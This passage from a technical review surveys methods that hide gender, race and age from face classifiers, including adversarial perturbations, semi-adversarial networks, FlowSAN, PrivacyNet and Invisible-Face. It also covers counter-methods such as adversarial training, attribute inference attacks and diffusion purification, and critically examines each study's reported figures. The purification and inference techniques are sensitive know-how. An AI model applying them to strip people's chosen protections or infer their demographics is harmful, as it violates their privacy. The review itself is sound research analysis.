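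Reversing the commercial classifier's answers on MUCT would give the right gender 90.1% of the time. To prevent this, Mirjalili suggests altering only a random share of the stored pictures. With half of them altered, the classifier would be wrong about (5.1% + 90.1%)/2 = 47.6% of the time, which is close to guessing.

### Hiding some attributes and keeping others

Altering an image to change one attribute can easily change others. When Rozsa and colleagues flipped the label "Wearing Lipstick", for instance, "Attractive" and "Heavy Makeup" flipped as well. Chhabra, Singh and colleagues (2018) note this side effect in *Anonymizing k-Facial Attributes via Adversarial Perturbations* and propose a method that lets users choose which attributes to change and which to keep. An earlier method by Sim and Zhang could adjust gender, age and ethnicity separately, but according to Mirjalili the resulting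 faces were no longer useful for recognition.

Chhabra and colleagues look for an altered picture T that minimises

f(T) + ‖I − T‖² + D(I, T)

Here, I is the original picture. The middle term is the sum of the squared pixel changes, which keeps the alteration faint. D is the distance between the two pictures' templates, so the face matcher does influence this search.

The first term, f(T), deals with the chosen attributes. For each of them, the method sets a target label. If the user wants to hide an attribute, the target is a wrong label, and if the user wants to keep it, the target is the present one. In slightly simplified notation,

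f(T) = Σ max(−c, r − p)

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the target label and r is the highest probability it gives to any other label. The sum runs over all the chosen attributes. For a man whose picture is 90% "male" and 10% "female", with "female" as the target, r − p is 0.8. It falls as "female" gains ground, and reaches its minimum once "female" leads by the margin c. For an attribute the user wants to keep, the term rises if the alteration starts to weaken the present label.

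The researchers trained a version of VGGFace, a face recognition network, to classify facial attributes, then used its gradient to alter each picture over 10,000 iterations. On CelebA, they hid gender, smiling and attractiveness together. Gender accuracy fell from 87.70% to 3.89% on men's pictures and from 80.36% to 0% on women's. For smiling and attractiveness, accuracy fell below 0.5%. In another test, they hid the same three attributes while keeping "Heavy Makeup" and "High Cheekbones". They show that the scores for the hidden attributes flipped and those for the other two held, but they give no error rates for this test.

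When gender was the only hidden attribute, the classifier mislabelled all 3,706 MUCT pictures. Chhabra and colleagues compare this favourably with Mirjalili and Ross, whose method left some labels correct. But the comparison is uneven, because the two methods were tested against different classifiers and Chhabra and colleagues had access to the gradient of theirs. Reversing the classifier's answers would also give the correct gender for every altered picture, whereas the classifier was right about only 91% of the pictures before they were altered.

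The researchers tested recognition with OpenFace, the matcher whose templates they used in the search, and with VGGFace. On MUCT they searched for each altered face among reference photographs, and on LFW they compared an original with an altered picture in each of 6,000 pairs. The recognition curves changed little with either matcher. The VGGFace result is more informative, because the search did not optimise VGGFace's match scores and the gender classifier under attack was built from the same network. However, the researchers hid only gender in these tests, so they did not show that a face still matches after several attributes have changed at once, although that is the method's main selling point.

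### Limiting the noise to what people overlook

Chhabra and colleagues penalise large changes but set no upper limit on their size. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2024), in *Facial soft-biometrics obfuscation through adversarial attacks*, wanted to protect pictures people post online without spoiling the images. They modified four existing attacks to limit both the average noise and the largest change to any single pixel.

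Two of the attacks are FGSM and PGD. DeepFool treats the boundary between two labels as flat, takes the shortest step across it, and repeats this until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that drops to zero once the wrong label has the highest score. Chhabra and colleagues based their function f on this penalty.

*IVORY* (Shahriyar, Wright and Barton, 2025) uses the same limits in its own experiments and explains how they were chosen. Carletti and colleagues showed five people pictures with different amounts of noise to find the strongest noise the viewers could not see. They then limited the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any value in the picture, to 15, and the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to 900.

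Limits of this size make sense only if the values run from 0 to 255. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the size Shahriyar and colleagues used, has 150,528 values. A change with an ℓ2 norm of 900, spread evenly, alters each value by about 2.3 levels. An attack that changed some values by the full 15 levels could change only 3,600 of them, or 2.4%. The ℓ2 limit is therefore stricter for noise that covers the whole picture. Five observers are very few, and people vary in how well they notice noise on a smooth cheek or a plain background.

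The method takes at most four seconds per picture. Carletti and colleagues tested it on gender, age and ethnicity with three networks, VGG16, SENet and MobileNetV3, and report that it worked in both white-box and black-box tests. The black-box result is encouraging for someone who does not know which software will analyze a picture, but networks trained for the same task on the same data can resemble each other more than unrelated companies' products do. Shahriyar and colleagues used the same three networks and acknowledge that their own black-box tests are closer to a "gray-box" setting, since the person protecting the picture and the person classifying it train on the same dataset.

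Carletti and colleagues aimed to hide the attributes while preserving picture quality. They did not list recognition as a goal, and their abstract mentions no test with a face matcher. Attacks on identity show that even faint noise can prevent a match. The study is therefore evidence that gender can be hidden in a social media picture with little visible change, but not that a passport system would still accept the picture.

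### Fitted to a known classifier

The table for Mirjalili and Ross's method shows that an alteration can fool the classifier that guided it but barely affect another. When IntraFace guided the search, its error rate on MUCT rose from 14.9% to 76.6%, but the commercial classifier's rose only from 5.1% to 5.4%. On LFW, the commercial classifier's error rate fell slightly. Alterations guided by the commercial classifier transferred somewhat better, raising IntraFace's error rate to about 24% on both datasets.

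This is expected from a search that stops as soon as a particular classifier's output changes. Another classifier responds to different details and has a different boundary between male and female, so an image that has just crossed one boundary may still be far from the other. Mirjalili reports that the alterations of Chhabra and colleagues also failed to transfer to unfamiliar classifiers. The attacks used by Carletti and colleagues also start from a known network, though their results suggest that the noise can transfer to similar networks. Only face mixing avoids depending on a particular classifier, because it doesn't use one.

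Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross (2018) point out in *Gender Privacy* that the person altering a picture may not know which classifier somebody will use on it. A database owner could repeat the search for every classifier on the market, using hundreds or thousands of readings per picture, but not for classifiers that appear later. Someone who posts a photograph online has even less control, because other people can keep copies and try new classifiers on them years later.

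## Networks trained to mislead unfamiliar gender classifiers

To avoid repeating the search for every classifier, Mirjalili and colleagues trained a network to alter faces in general. After this one-time training, the network alters any photograph in a single pass, without running a gender classifier or a face matcher. The researchers hoped that the altered photographs would also mislead "unseen" classifiers, meaning those not used in training. They named the design a semi-adversarial network (SAN) because its pictures are meant to mislead gender classifiers but not face matchers.

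### How a semi-adversarial network learns

During training, a SAN combines three networks. An autoencoder compresses each photograph and rebuilds it with changes. A gender classifier, the small one that reached 96.14% accuracy on CelebA, predicts gender from the rebuilt picture. VGG-Face converts the picture into a template of 2,622 numbers, which is used to check whether it still resembles the person. The researchers call the gender classifier and VGG-Face auxiliary because they only supply feedback. They keep the parameters of both fixed and discard them after training.

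The autoencoder also uses two average faces, called prototypes. One is the average of 65,160 pictures of men from CelebA and the other of 92,190 pictures of women. They give the network a rough model of how men's and women's pictures differ. A photograph passes through the autoencoder as follows:

1. The grey-scale photograph, 224 by 224 pixels, enters together with the prototype of the person's own gender.
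2. Two convolutional layers compress them into 12 maps of 56 by 56, or 37,632 numbers. The photograph alone has 50,176 pixels, so the network cannot simply copy everything.
3. Two more layers expand the result into 128 maps of the original size.
4. The network adds a prototype again, and a final layer merges everything into one grey picture.

The prototype in step 4 determines which image the network produces. The prototype for the person's own gender gives a same-gender output, which should look like the original. If the network uses the other prototype, it produces the opposite-gender output, which is meant to hide gender. The researchers also tested a neutral prototype, a weighted mean of the two average faces, but did not train with it.

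Whoever runs the network therefore needs to know the person's gender label to choose the prototypes. This is easy for someone altering their own photograph, but a database owner who never recorded gender would first have to run a gender classifier on everyone.

Before any of this affects gender, the autoencoder learns to reproduce photographs. A loss called J_D compares its same-gender output with the original pixel by pixel. In the second stage, the researchers replace J_D with two other losses. The first deals with gender:

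J_G = S(y, G(X′ₛ)) + S(1 − y, G(X′ₒ))

Here X′ₛ is the same-gender output, X′ₒ is the opposite-gender output, and y is the true label, 1 for male and 0 for female. G is the auxiliary classifier's probability of "male". S is the cross-entropy, which is small when this probability is close to the desired label and grows quickly as the two move apart.

For example, suppose the photograph shows a woman (y = 0), and the classifier gives a 10% probability of "male" to the same-gender output and 20% to the opposite-gender output. The first term is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. The second is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, because the opposite-gender output is meant to be classified as "male" and the classifier still favors "female". If training raises the 20% to 90%, the second term also falls to 0.11.

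Training also rewards a correct reading of the same-gender output. Privacy doesn't require this, but Mirjalili and colleagues found that without it the perturbations overfitted and worked only on the auxiliary classifier. A plausible explanation is that both outputs come from the same layers, so a hidden pattern that always misleads this one classifier would spoil the same-gender output too. The network therefore has to use the difference between the prototypes, which reflects real differences between the pictures of men and women.

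The second loss deals with identity:

J_M = ‖R(X′ₛ) − R(X)‖²

R is the VGG-Face template and X is the original photograph, so J_M is the squared distance between the templates of the original and altered images. The researchers add J_G and J_M with equal weight.

J_M contains only the same-gender output, so nothing in the loss directly penalises the network when the opposite-gender picture, the one people would use, stops resembling the person. That picture has some indirect protection because the two outputs share every layer and differ only in the prototype added near the end.

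### Results on commercial software

Because the autoencoder had been trained to satisfy the auxiliary networks, Mirjalili and colleagues used other software for the tests. They predicted gender with IntraFace and a commercial classifier, and compared faces with a commercial matcher. They do not name the commercial products. The test pictures came from a part of CelebA not used in training and from three other collections, including AR-face, which has pictures of 136 people.

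| | CelebA | MUCT | LFW | AR-face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial classifier: error on originals | 2.2% | 5.1% | 2.8% | 9.3% |
| After the SAN | 13.6% | 25.4% | 18.8% | 26.9% |
| After face mixing | 42.4% | 53.9% | 46.1% | 40.6% |
| IntraFace: error on originals | 19.7% | 8.0% | 33.4% | 16.9% |
| After the SAN | 39.3% | 39.2% | 72.5% | 53.8% |
| After face mixing | 44.6% | 57.7% | 70.9% | 54.2% |
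| Matcher: TMR at 1% FMR on originals | not given | 99.88% | 90.29% | 94.97% |
| After the SAN | not given | 98.44% | 83.45% | 90.81% |

The SAN's effect on gender classification transfers to a commercial classifier it never used. It raised that classifier's error on MUCT to 25.4%, whereas Mirjalili and Ross's triangle-by-triangle search, when guided by IntraFace, had barely affected the classifier there. This is still weak protection for someone who wants to hide their gender, because the commercial classifier correctly classified 86.4% of the altered CelebA pictures and 81.2% of the altered LFW pictures.

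IntraFace was easier to mislead. It mislabelled 72.5% of the altered pictures from LFW, but it was already a poor gender classifier for that collection, mislabelling a third of the unaltered pictures.

With the opposite-gender outputs, matching suffered little on MUCT, where the pictures are easy for the matcher. Out of 1,000 same-person pairs, it would reject about 16 instead of one. On LFW, whose news photographs were taken in widely varying conditions, rejections would rise from 97 to 166 per 1,000. The same-gender and neutral outputs did much better there, with TMRs of 90.02% and 88.47%. Some of the gap must come from the larger change to the face, but one would also expect a gap if J_M ignores the opposite-gender output.

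Face mixing, the older method of Othman and Ross, brought the commercial classifier much closer to random guessing. But it also made the matcher so inaccurate that Mirjalili and colleagues describe the mixed faces as de-identified. The SAN had a much smaller effect on gender classification because it also had to keep the person recognisable.

### An ensemble of five networks

Each SAN learns from one gender classifier, so the changes it finds may only work on similar classifiers. Mirjalili and colleagues added in 2018 that a human could still tell the person's gender in many pictures altered by the original SAN. In principle, some classifier could too.

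To mislead unfamiliar classifiers, the researchers used an ensemble of five SANs, each trained with a different auxiliary gender classifier. If the auxiliary classifiers make different mistakes, the SANs should learn different alterations, and at least one should mislead any given classifier. The four extra networks don't help if the auxiliary classifiers are all similar.

The researchers compared three ways of making the classifiers differ:

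- In the first, each classifier started from different random parameters.
- In the second, each also saw extra copies of pictures of certain people, chosen at random and making up 10% of the training images.
- In the third, the researchers instead copied a random tenth of the pictures of Black people 40 times, using a different tenth for each classifier. CelebA contains relatively few such pictures.

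The classifiers from the third scheme differed most in their mistakes. They were also more accurate on MORPH, a collection in which 77% of the pictures show Black people. Their average error there was 5.55%, compared with 6.33% and 6.34% for the other two schemes. The researchers built the final ensemble from the third scheme's classifiers.

They also replaced the two prototypes with eight, one for each combination of gender, age group (young or old) and race (Black or white). The average woman in CelebA differs from the average man in more than gender, so a network using the opposite-gender prototype might also change the person's apparent age or race. With eight prototypes, a young white woman's picture is combined with that of the average young white man.

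The test used nine unseen gender classifiers and four matchers. The paper plots the results as curves but gives no numbers. Matching changed little with the commercial matcher and the public matcher DR-GAN, and somewhat more with FaceNet and OpenFace. The effect on gender classification varied widely, and some of the five SANs made a classifier more accurate than it was on the original images. But for every classifier, at least one of the five altered images made gender harder to classify.

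The person altering the photograph can't tell which of the five is the right one without knowing the classifier, so the researchers suggest picking one at random. This misled unseen classifiers better than the original SAN in most cases, but it gives up the main advantage of having five.

### FlowSAN and the cost of stronger alterations

Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross (2019) acknowledge in *FlowSAN* that the ensemble still did not generalise well to all the gender classifiers and matchers they had tried. FlowSAN also uses several different SANs but runs them in sequence, so that each alters the output of the one before.

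The SANs are also trained in sequence. The first learns from ordinary photographs and then alters the entire training set. The second learns from these altered pictures, with feedback from a different gender classifier, and passes its results to the third. If one network's changes don't affect a certain kind of classifier, a later network may add changes that do.

Small losses of identity could add up along such a chain. To limit this, every SAN compares the template of its output with that of the original photograph, even though its input has already changed. The matching loss also now applies to the opposite-gender output. The FlowSAN paper describes this as the original design, but the 2017 formula uses the same-gender output.

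In one example, a gender classifier gave a man's photograph an 80% probability of being male. The probability was still 80% after the first SAN, then fell to 56%, 34%, 14% and 6% after the next four. The match score with the original fell much more slowly, from 98% after the first SAN to 91% after the fifth.

For the full test, Mirjalili and colleagues used six unseen gender classifiers and four unseen matchers. They trained three of the classifiers, one on MORPH, one on LFW and one on both. They report the equal error rate (EER). For a gender classifier, this is the error rate at the threshold where it mislabels equal shares of men and women, so an EER of 50% is equivalent to guessing. The figures are averages over CelebA, MORPH, MUCT and RaFD, a collection of posed portraits. "Random pick" means one output chosen at random from the earlier ensemble of five.

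| Gender EER | Originals | Face mixing | Random pick | Three SANs in sequence | Five in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial classifier | 13% | 48% | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| IntraFace | 10% | 46% | 41% | 65% | 80% |
| AFFACT | 9% | 46% | 32% | 38% | 45% |
| Trained on MORPH | 10% | 46% | 38% | 53% | 75% |
| Trained on LFW | 12% | 47% | 25% | 48% | 59% |
| Trained on both | 5% | 46% | 32% | 51% | 57% |
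| Average | 10% | 46% | 31% | 49% | 64% |
| Matching: average TMR at 0.1% FMR | 76.3% | 9.1% | 65.6% | 61.9% | 35.4% |

The researchers recommend using three SANs in sequence, which brings the average to almost exactly 50%. With five, the average rises to 64%, so an observer could again learn something about gender by reversing the labels.

The average error rate of 49% partly comes from combining rates well below and well above 50%. AFFACT, a public attribute classifier, was wrong 38% of the time, which is still better than guessing, while IntraFace was wrong 65% of the time, so reversing its labels would make them right that often. The altered images still misled the classifiers much more than the originals, which the same classifiers labeled correctly about 90% of the time. But the researchers seem to have settled on three SANs after looking at results from these same six classifiers.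 The best number for a seventh classifier could be two or five, and someone altering a picture would have no way to know the right number.

When the researchers averaged the pictures from three of the ensemble's SANs instead of picking one, the commercial classifier's EER strangely fell to 5%, well below the 13% on the unaltered photographs. Averaging may cancel changes that point in different directions, as it does noise, but that alone would not explain why the classifier did better than on the unaltered photographs. Anyone combining such methods would have to check that they don't make gender easier to classify.

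FlowSAN also makes face matching less accurate. Out of 1,000 same-person pairs, the four matchers accepted an average of 763 before the alteration and 619 after three SANs, a loss of nearly one in five accepted matches. An early version of the paper concluded that matching accuracy "is retained", which the published version softened to "mostly retained". The matchers did poorly on CelebA even with the original images, on which the commercial one reached only 85.6%. FlowSAN's 61.9% is still far higher than the 9.1% for face mixing, so it was the first of these methods to combine gender readings near chance with a usable match rate on a range of unfamiliar software. That rate would still be too low for a system that depends on few false rejections.

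### PrivacyNet and the choice of attributes

The earlier SANs hide only gender and work on greyscale images. *PrivacyNet* (Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross, 2020) extended the method to colour images and let the user hide any combination of gender, race and age.

PrivacyNet is a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator, which makes pictures, together with a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. The generator in PrivacyNet receives a photograph and a list of target labels, such as "male, Caucasian, under 30", and alters the face to fit them. Its loss has four parts:

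L = L_real + 4·L_attr + 4·L_match + 4·L_cycle

L_real is low when the discriminator classifies the altered picture as a real photograph, and L_attr is low when an attribute classifier assigns it the target labels. L_match is the squared distance between the VGG-Face templates of the original and altered faces. To compute L_cycle, the generator alters the picture and then changes the result back to the original labels. L_cycle measures how far the pixels of this reconstruction are from those of the original. The generator can't restore details of the face that it has discarded, so this term pushes it to keep whatever it doesn't need to change.

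The user can choose whether to change gender, whether to change race, and whether to leave age alone or set it to one of three age groups. That makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 settings, 15 of which change something. Race has only two labels, Caucasian and African descent, because the training data contained too few pictures of other groups.

The researchers trained PrivacyNet on CelebA and MORPH and tested it on five datasets. When they altered gender, the equal error rate of a commercial gender classifier rose to between 20% and 40%, and those of AFFACT and IntraFace rose to more than 60%. When they altered only race or age, the gender classifiers stayed about as accurate as before, so the user's choice of attribute has the intended effect.

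Race was harder to hide. The EER of commercial race-classification software rose from about 1% to about 20% on CelebA and on UTKFace, a collection labelled by age, gender and race, but only to about 10% on MORPH and MUCT. Changing faces towards the over-45 group produced the largest age errors, about 15 to 20 years, compared with about 5 years when the researchers left age alone. Changing them towards the middle age group had hardly any effect.

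PrivacyNet measured matching on four of the collections, with three matchers that it had not used in training. Its curves, which show the range over all 15 settings, stay close to those for the original images. But the paper gives no TMR at a fixed FMR, so any drop in matching accuracy can't be compared directly with FlowSAN's 14 percentage points.

As a control, the researchers trained a similar GAN without the matcher. Its faces looked more realistic and misled the gender classifiers more, but matching declined severely. Including the matcher in training is therefore important for preserving identity, and at least in this design, some of what makes a face readable as male or female also makes it recognisable.

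### Realistic faces from fused segments

PrivacyNet's pictures can contain visible artefacts, which matters if a human has to look at them. In *Enhancing Gender Privacy with Photo-Realistic Fusion of Disentangled Spatial Segments* (2024), Rot, Križaj and colleagues describe PriDSS, a method that aims to produce pictures that look like ordinary photographs but leave the person's gender unclear to both people and software.

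PriDSS uses StyleGAN2, a network that generates realistic faces from lists of numbers called latent codes. Similar codes give similar faces, so software can combine parts of two codes to generate a face that blends the two faces smoothly. PriDSS keeps the original person's hair and background, as well as the eyes, nose and mouth, which are assumed to carry most of the identity. It takes the rest, such as skin texture or a beard, from a generated face of the opposite gender.

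The result depends on the second face, so the method tries several and scores each fused picture by

PIC = |2·P(male) − 1| − match score

The first part of the PIC value is 0 when a gender classifier is undecided and 1 when it is certain. The match score, which is subtracted from it, is the cosine similarity to the original. The method selects the candidate with the lowest PIC value. In one example from the paper, three fusions of the same woman had "male" probabilities of 0.596, 0.546 and 0.490, and match scores of 0.711, 0.707 and 0.682. Their PIC values are about −0.52, −0.62 and −0.66, so the method would choose the third, although it resembles her least. Generating and scoring one candidate takes about 1.8 seconds on a powerful desktop computer.

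The researchers compared PriDSS with PrivacyNet on 2,000 faces generated by StyleGAN2. They classified gender with the DeepFace software and measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

| | Originals | PrivacyNet | PriDSS |
|---|---|---|---|
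| Gender AUC | 0.981 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Matching EER | not given | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Distance from real-looking originals (FID) | not given | 57.5 | 25.4 |

The last row gives the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images using statistics from a neural network. Lower values mean that the altered pictures look more like the originals. PriDSS produces clearly more realistic images, but PrivacyNet hides gender slightly better and causes about a tenth as many matching errors.

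The matching test was also easy. Generated faces have no second photograph, so Rot and colleagues compared each face with its own altered copy. An EER of 6.8% even on this test suggests that the eyes, nose and mouth are not the only features that carry identity.

It is also unclear how well PriDSS transfers, because the paper does not name the trained gender classifier used in the selection step. If it was the same DeepFace classifier used in the test, PriDSS chose its pictures by the measure on which it was later judged. PrivacyNet had no such advantage, since it was already trained before the test.

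### Training against a classifier that adapts

In the original SAN, the auxiliary gender classifier stays fixed during training. PrivacyNet trains its attribute classifier alongside the generator, but only on unaltered photographs, so that classifier doesn't learn to classify altered ones either. In both cases, the altering network may learn to exploit a weakness that other classifiers don't have, and nothing in the training corrects that weakness.

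One possible remedy is to keep training the gender classifier on the altered pictures. Once it could classify them correctly despite one kind of change, the altering network would have to learn another. This should favour changes that reduce the gender information in the picture over ones that exploit a quirk of a particular classifier.

Instead of flipping labels, the network could also push all faces towards the same one. If a classifier labels everybody female, the label no longer distinguishes men from women, and an observer can't recover the gender by reversing it. But the observer could still use the score behind the label. If altered men score 0.3 for "male" and altered women 0.1, both count as female at the usual threshold of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.2 separates them perfectly. Evaluating such a method would therefore require a metric that accounts for different thresholds, such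 as the EER or AUC, as well as a count of wrong labels.

### Altering only part of the face

In *Invisible-Face*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) developed a tool for altering the personal pictures people post online, where users would probably reject a face that looks artificial. They imagine a social media platform altering pictures before publishing them, so that outsiders who collect them in bulk can't easily sort people by gender, age or race.

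The tool first looks for a small rectangle of the face that contains most of the information about these attributes. It starts with a large rectangle and tries smaller ones, scoring each by its area plus a measure of how much a classifier's predictions change when the rest of the face is hidden. Lower scores are better. The search method, simulated annealing, sometimes accepts a worse rectangle early on so that it doesn't get stuck on the first fairly good one.

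A GAN then computes a perturbation for that rectangle, limited to 8 of the 255 grey levels. During training, a second component adds a small step in the direction of the gradient, as in FGSM. To keep this direction from fitting one classifier too closely, the researchers average the gradient over ten slightly varied copies of the picture and across attributes. Processing one picture takes about 1.45 seconds.

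Yang and colleagues count a success only if the classifier gets all the chosen attributes wrong. For gender, age and race, they made perturbations with one of six convolutional networks and tried them on the other five. The success rate fell by an average of 17.2% from its level on the network used to make them. For most of the other methods they tried, it fell by more than 60%.

They then tested the tool on face analysis services from four Chinese companies, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Face++, with about 6,000 pictures, this time targeting gender, age and facial expression. The researchers call the success rate moderate, although it was the highest among the perturbation methods designed for anonymity. The harmonic mean of the success rate and a measure of how natural the picture looks ranged from 0.59 to 0.66 across the services. Since naturalness can't exceed 1, even the lowest score implies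 that the service got all three attributes, including gender, wrong in at least 41% of the pictures.

That compares well with the original SAN's 13.6% to 26.9% on a commercial classifier, though the services and pictures differed. An image-editing method that redraws much of the face had the strongest results on the four services, but such methods scored poorly on naturalness.

Yang and colleagues asked 30 volunteers how much of the original information the altered pictures kept and how natural they looked. The ratings show that friends would recognise the person, but not whether software would, because the study did not run a face matcher. Even so, Yang and colleagues suggest the tool for online identity checks, where access depends on a matcher. Small changes to a small area may well leave the matcher's template mostly intact, but this needs testing.

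One of their side results is weak evidence that it could work. They tried eight recent tools that hide a person's identity and found that these misled classifiers about gender, age and race all at once in fewer than 3% of cases. Perturbations aimed at matchers thus rarely change all three attributes, but they could often change gender alone, which this count would miss. The result also doesn't show whether a perturbation aimed at gender would leave matchers unaffected.

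### How far the effect transfers

Mirjalili and colleagues call an alteration transferable if it misleads some other classifier, and generalisable if it misleads every classifier. The SANs, PrivacyNet and Invisible-Face are all transferable. No finite number of tests can prove that an alteration is generalisable. For privacy, the most accurate classifier matters more than the average one, because an observer can choose it.

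Commercial software has been harder to fool for most of the SAN family. With PrivacyNet, the commercial classifier had an EER of 20% to 40%, while AFFACT and IntraFace exceeded 60%. With a random pick from the ensemble, its EER was 18%, the lowest of the six classifiers. FlowSAN is the exception, because AFFACT did slightly better than the commercial product after three SANs. The tests don't show why commercial software is usually harder to fool, but companies may train on larger and more varied collections of faces, which would make their classifiers less dependent on the details that a SAN learns to change.

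The same small group of researchers developed and tested the SAN, the ensemble, FlowSAN and PrivacyNet, so results from other laboratories are stronger evidence. PrivacyNet has two such results. Rot and colleagues measured a gender AUC of 0.54 with DeepFace, which is close to guessing. Yang and colleagues found that PrivacyNet performed well on the four commercial services, though they had to rebuild it from its description because they found no public code. Both results support the claim that PrivacyNet can mislead classifiers its developers never used.

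The tests have not kept up with the software people now use to analyse pictures. None of these studies lists a transformer among its gender classifiers. A transformer relates all parts of an image to each other, whereas a convolutional network builds up from local patterns. Some of the commercial services might use transformers, but their designs are secret. The studies also do not test general vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture and can state a person's apparent gender without special training for the task.

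Methods that mislead convolutional networks may not mislead vision-language models. Even among the six convolutional networks that Yang and colleagues tried, the largest, VGG-16, was harder for most methods to mislead. A vision-language model could also use clues that these methods leave in place. PriDSS deliberately keeps the person's hair, and Invisible-Face changes only a rectangle of the face and leaves the clothes unaltered. Yang and colleagues accept that a human can still see the gender in their altered pictures, and a model trained on very many captioned photographs may recognize it in a similar way.

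The gender classifiers used to test the SANs and PrivacyNet had also learned only from ordinary photographs. An operator who expects altered pictures can clean them before classifying them or train a classifier on them.

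## The sceptical view: defences that restore the gender reading

Sceptics argue that a perturbation hides gender only until someone cleans the image or trains a classifier on altered ones.

*Privacy Evaluation Protocols for the Evaluation of Soft-Biometric Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2020) turns this objection into a standard for testing. It assumes that someone who wants to read gender has the images or templates, computing power and a labelled collection of faces, and may know which method altered the data. The last assumption follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a protection should hold even if the enemy knows the system. The tests of the SANs and PrivacyNet did not meet this standard. Gender can also be read from protected templates, with up to about 90% accuracy using the attack in *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (2021).

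The same cleaning program can repair a biometric system or violate someone's privacy. If a police agency runs it on the photographs it searches with, a wanted man can no longer send the search to the wrong half of the database by flipping his gender label. If a data broker runs it on pictures from social media, it removes an alteration that the people in them chose. Shahriyar and colleagues describe their purification method, IVORY, as an attack on users who try to protect their privacy. They defend publishing it by arguing that people who rely on a weak protection need to know, so that they can take their pictures down.

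### Training a classifier on altered images

Adversarial training hardens a classifier by showing it perturbed images with the correct labels. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2023), in *Class Attribute Inference Attacks*, give the general formula, which for a gender classifier G is

min_θ Σ max_δ L(G(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The maximum is the highest loss L that a perturbation δ within the size limit ε can cause for a photograph x with label y. For the minimum, developers adjust the classifier's parameters θ to reduce the sum of these worst-case losses over all training photographs. Finding the exact worst case would take too long, so they approximate it with FGSM or PGD.

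This requires a lot of computation. With ten-step PGD, each update of the classifier needs ten gradients to make the perturbations and one more to adjust the parameters, about eleven times the usual work. Shahriyar and colleagues reduced the computation by fine-tuning an already trained network, MobileNetV3, instead of training one from scratch. It was the only network they hardened. They made two altered copies of each of 750,000 training photographs, one with PGD and one with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. That still gave them about 2.2 million images for each of three tasks.

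The table shows the accuracy of the ordinary and the hardened network. The researchers left the Carlini-Wagner attack out of the training.

| Test images | Gender: ordinary | Gender: hardened | Ethnicity: ordinary | Ethnicity: hardened | Age group: ordinary | Age group: hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.2% | 96.1% | 93.7% | 81.4% | 54.6% | 47.3% |
| PGD | 55.0% | 94.4% | 31.6% | 83.8% | 3.7% | 41.0% |
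| AutoAttack | 53.2% | 91.9% | 28.3% | 84.1% | 2.1% | 34.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 49.2% | 90.3% | 26.8% | 87.6% | 46.1% | 31.9% |

For gender, the hardened network makes about 11 more errors per 1,000 unaltered photographs and about 394 fewer per 1,000 photographs altered with PGD. Hardening therefore reduces the total number of errors once more than about 3% of photographs are altered in this way. For ethnicity, the hardened network makes 123 more errors per 1,000 unaltered photographs, so the share of altered photographs would have to exceed about 19%. The hardened ethnicity classifier even did worse on unaltered photographs than on altered ones, perhaps because two out of three of its training images were altered.

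The results were mixed for Carlini-Wagner, the attack left out of training. The hardened network classified gender slightly less accurately under this attack than under the two used in training, but it classified ethnicity more accurately. For age, it was 14 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network under Carlini-Wagner. An operator therefore can't assume that a classifier trained on some perturbations will cope with others. All three attacks add faint noise, and the experiment did not include semi-adversarial networks or face mixing, which change the image much more.

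### Robust face recognition may leak more

An operator might also want to harden the face recognition network, so that nobody can use a perturbation to avoid a match. Struppek and colleagues found that hardening a network in this way can expose the gender of the people it was trained to recognise.

They studied networks that choose a name from a fixed list of people. The person attacking such a network can submit images and see its scores, but has no photographs of the people on the list. To find out the gender of person number 351, for example, they would proceed as follows:

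1. Collect public photographs of other people.
2. Use a text-to-image model to make a male-looking and a female-looking version of each face, with everything else as similar as possible.
3. Discard the edits that did not work.
4. Submit the remaining pairs and see which version tends to get the higher score for person 351.

The attack works because the network gives higher scores to faces that share traits with the training photographs of that person. It can infer hair colour and racial appearance in the same way.

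Networks made robust by adversarial training leaked more of these attributes than ordinary networks, even when they were much less accurate at recognising people. According to Struppek and colleagues, a robust network relies on features that small perturbations cannot easily change, and these features are connected with sensitive attributes. This fits the finding of Leroy and colleagues that stable attributes such as gender most influence how a recognition network arranges faces.

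The result concerns the people in a network's training data, so it doesn't show that a hardened matcher would reveal more about a stranger's photograph. The networks tested also identified people from a fixed list of names, whereas most face matchers compare templates. The IVORY experiments two years later don't settle the question, because Shahriyar and colleagues hardened attribute classifiers, not recognition networks.

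### Cleaning an image with noise

Purification leaves the classifier alone and changes the image. DiffPure, a method from 2022, does this with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise a little at a time. The trick is to start from the altered photograph with some noise added:

x_t = √ᾱ · x* + √(1 − ᾱ) · n

Here x* is the altered photograph, n is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ᾱ sets the mix of the two, from only noise at ᾱ = 0 to the unchanged photograph at ᾱ = 1. The model then estimates the noise in x_t, removes part of it, and repeats until the picture looks clean. The operator passes the result to an ordinary gender classifier.

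Diffusion models commonly use pixel values from −1 to 1. On this scale, a perturbation of 8 grey levels is about 0.063. With ᾱ = 0.9, the formula shrinks it to 0.060 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.316, about five times as much. The perturbation is now hard to separate from the noise, so the model tends to remove both and fill in the lost detail with what it has learned about ordinary pictures. Adding noise without this removal step would not defeat the perturbation, because the noise's effects on a classifier mostly cancel out.

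The choice of ᾱ is a compromise between removing the perturbation and preserving the face. At 0.99, the noise is only 1.6 times as large as the perturbation, more of which may survive. At 0.5, the noise is 16 times as large, but the photograph keeps only 71% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.71. The model then has to generate much of the face itself, which could change the person's apparent gender or identity. After trying out settings, Shahriyar and colleagues chose a strength of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they used only a short part of the full noise schedule.

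### IVORY

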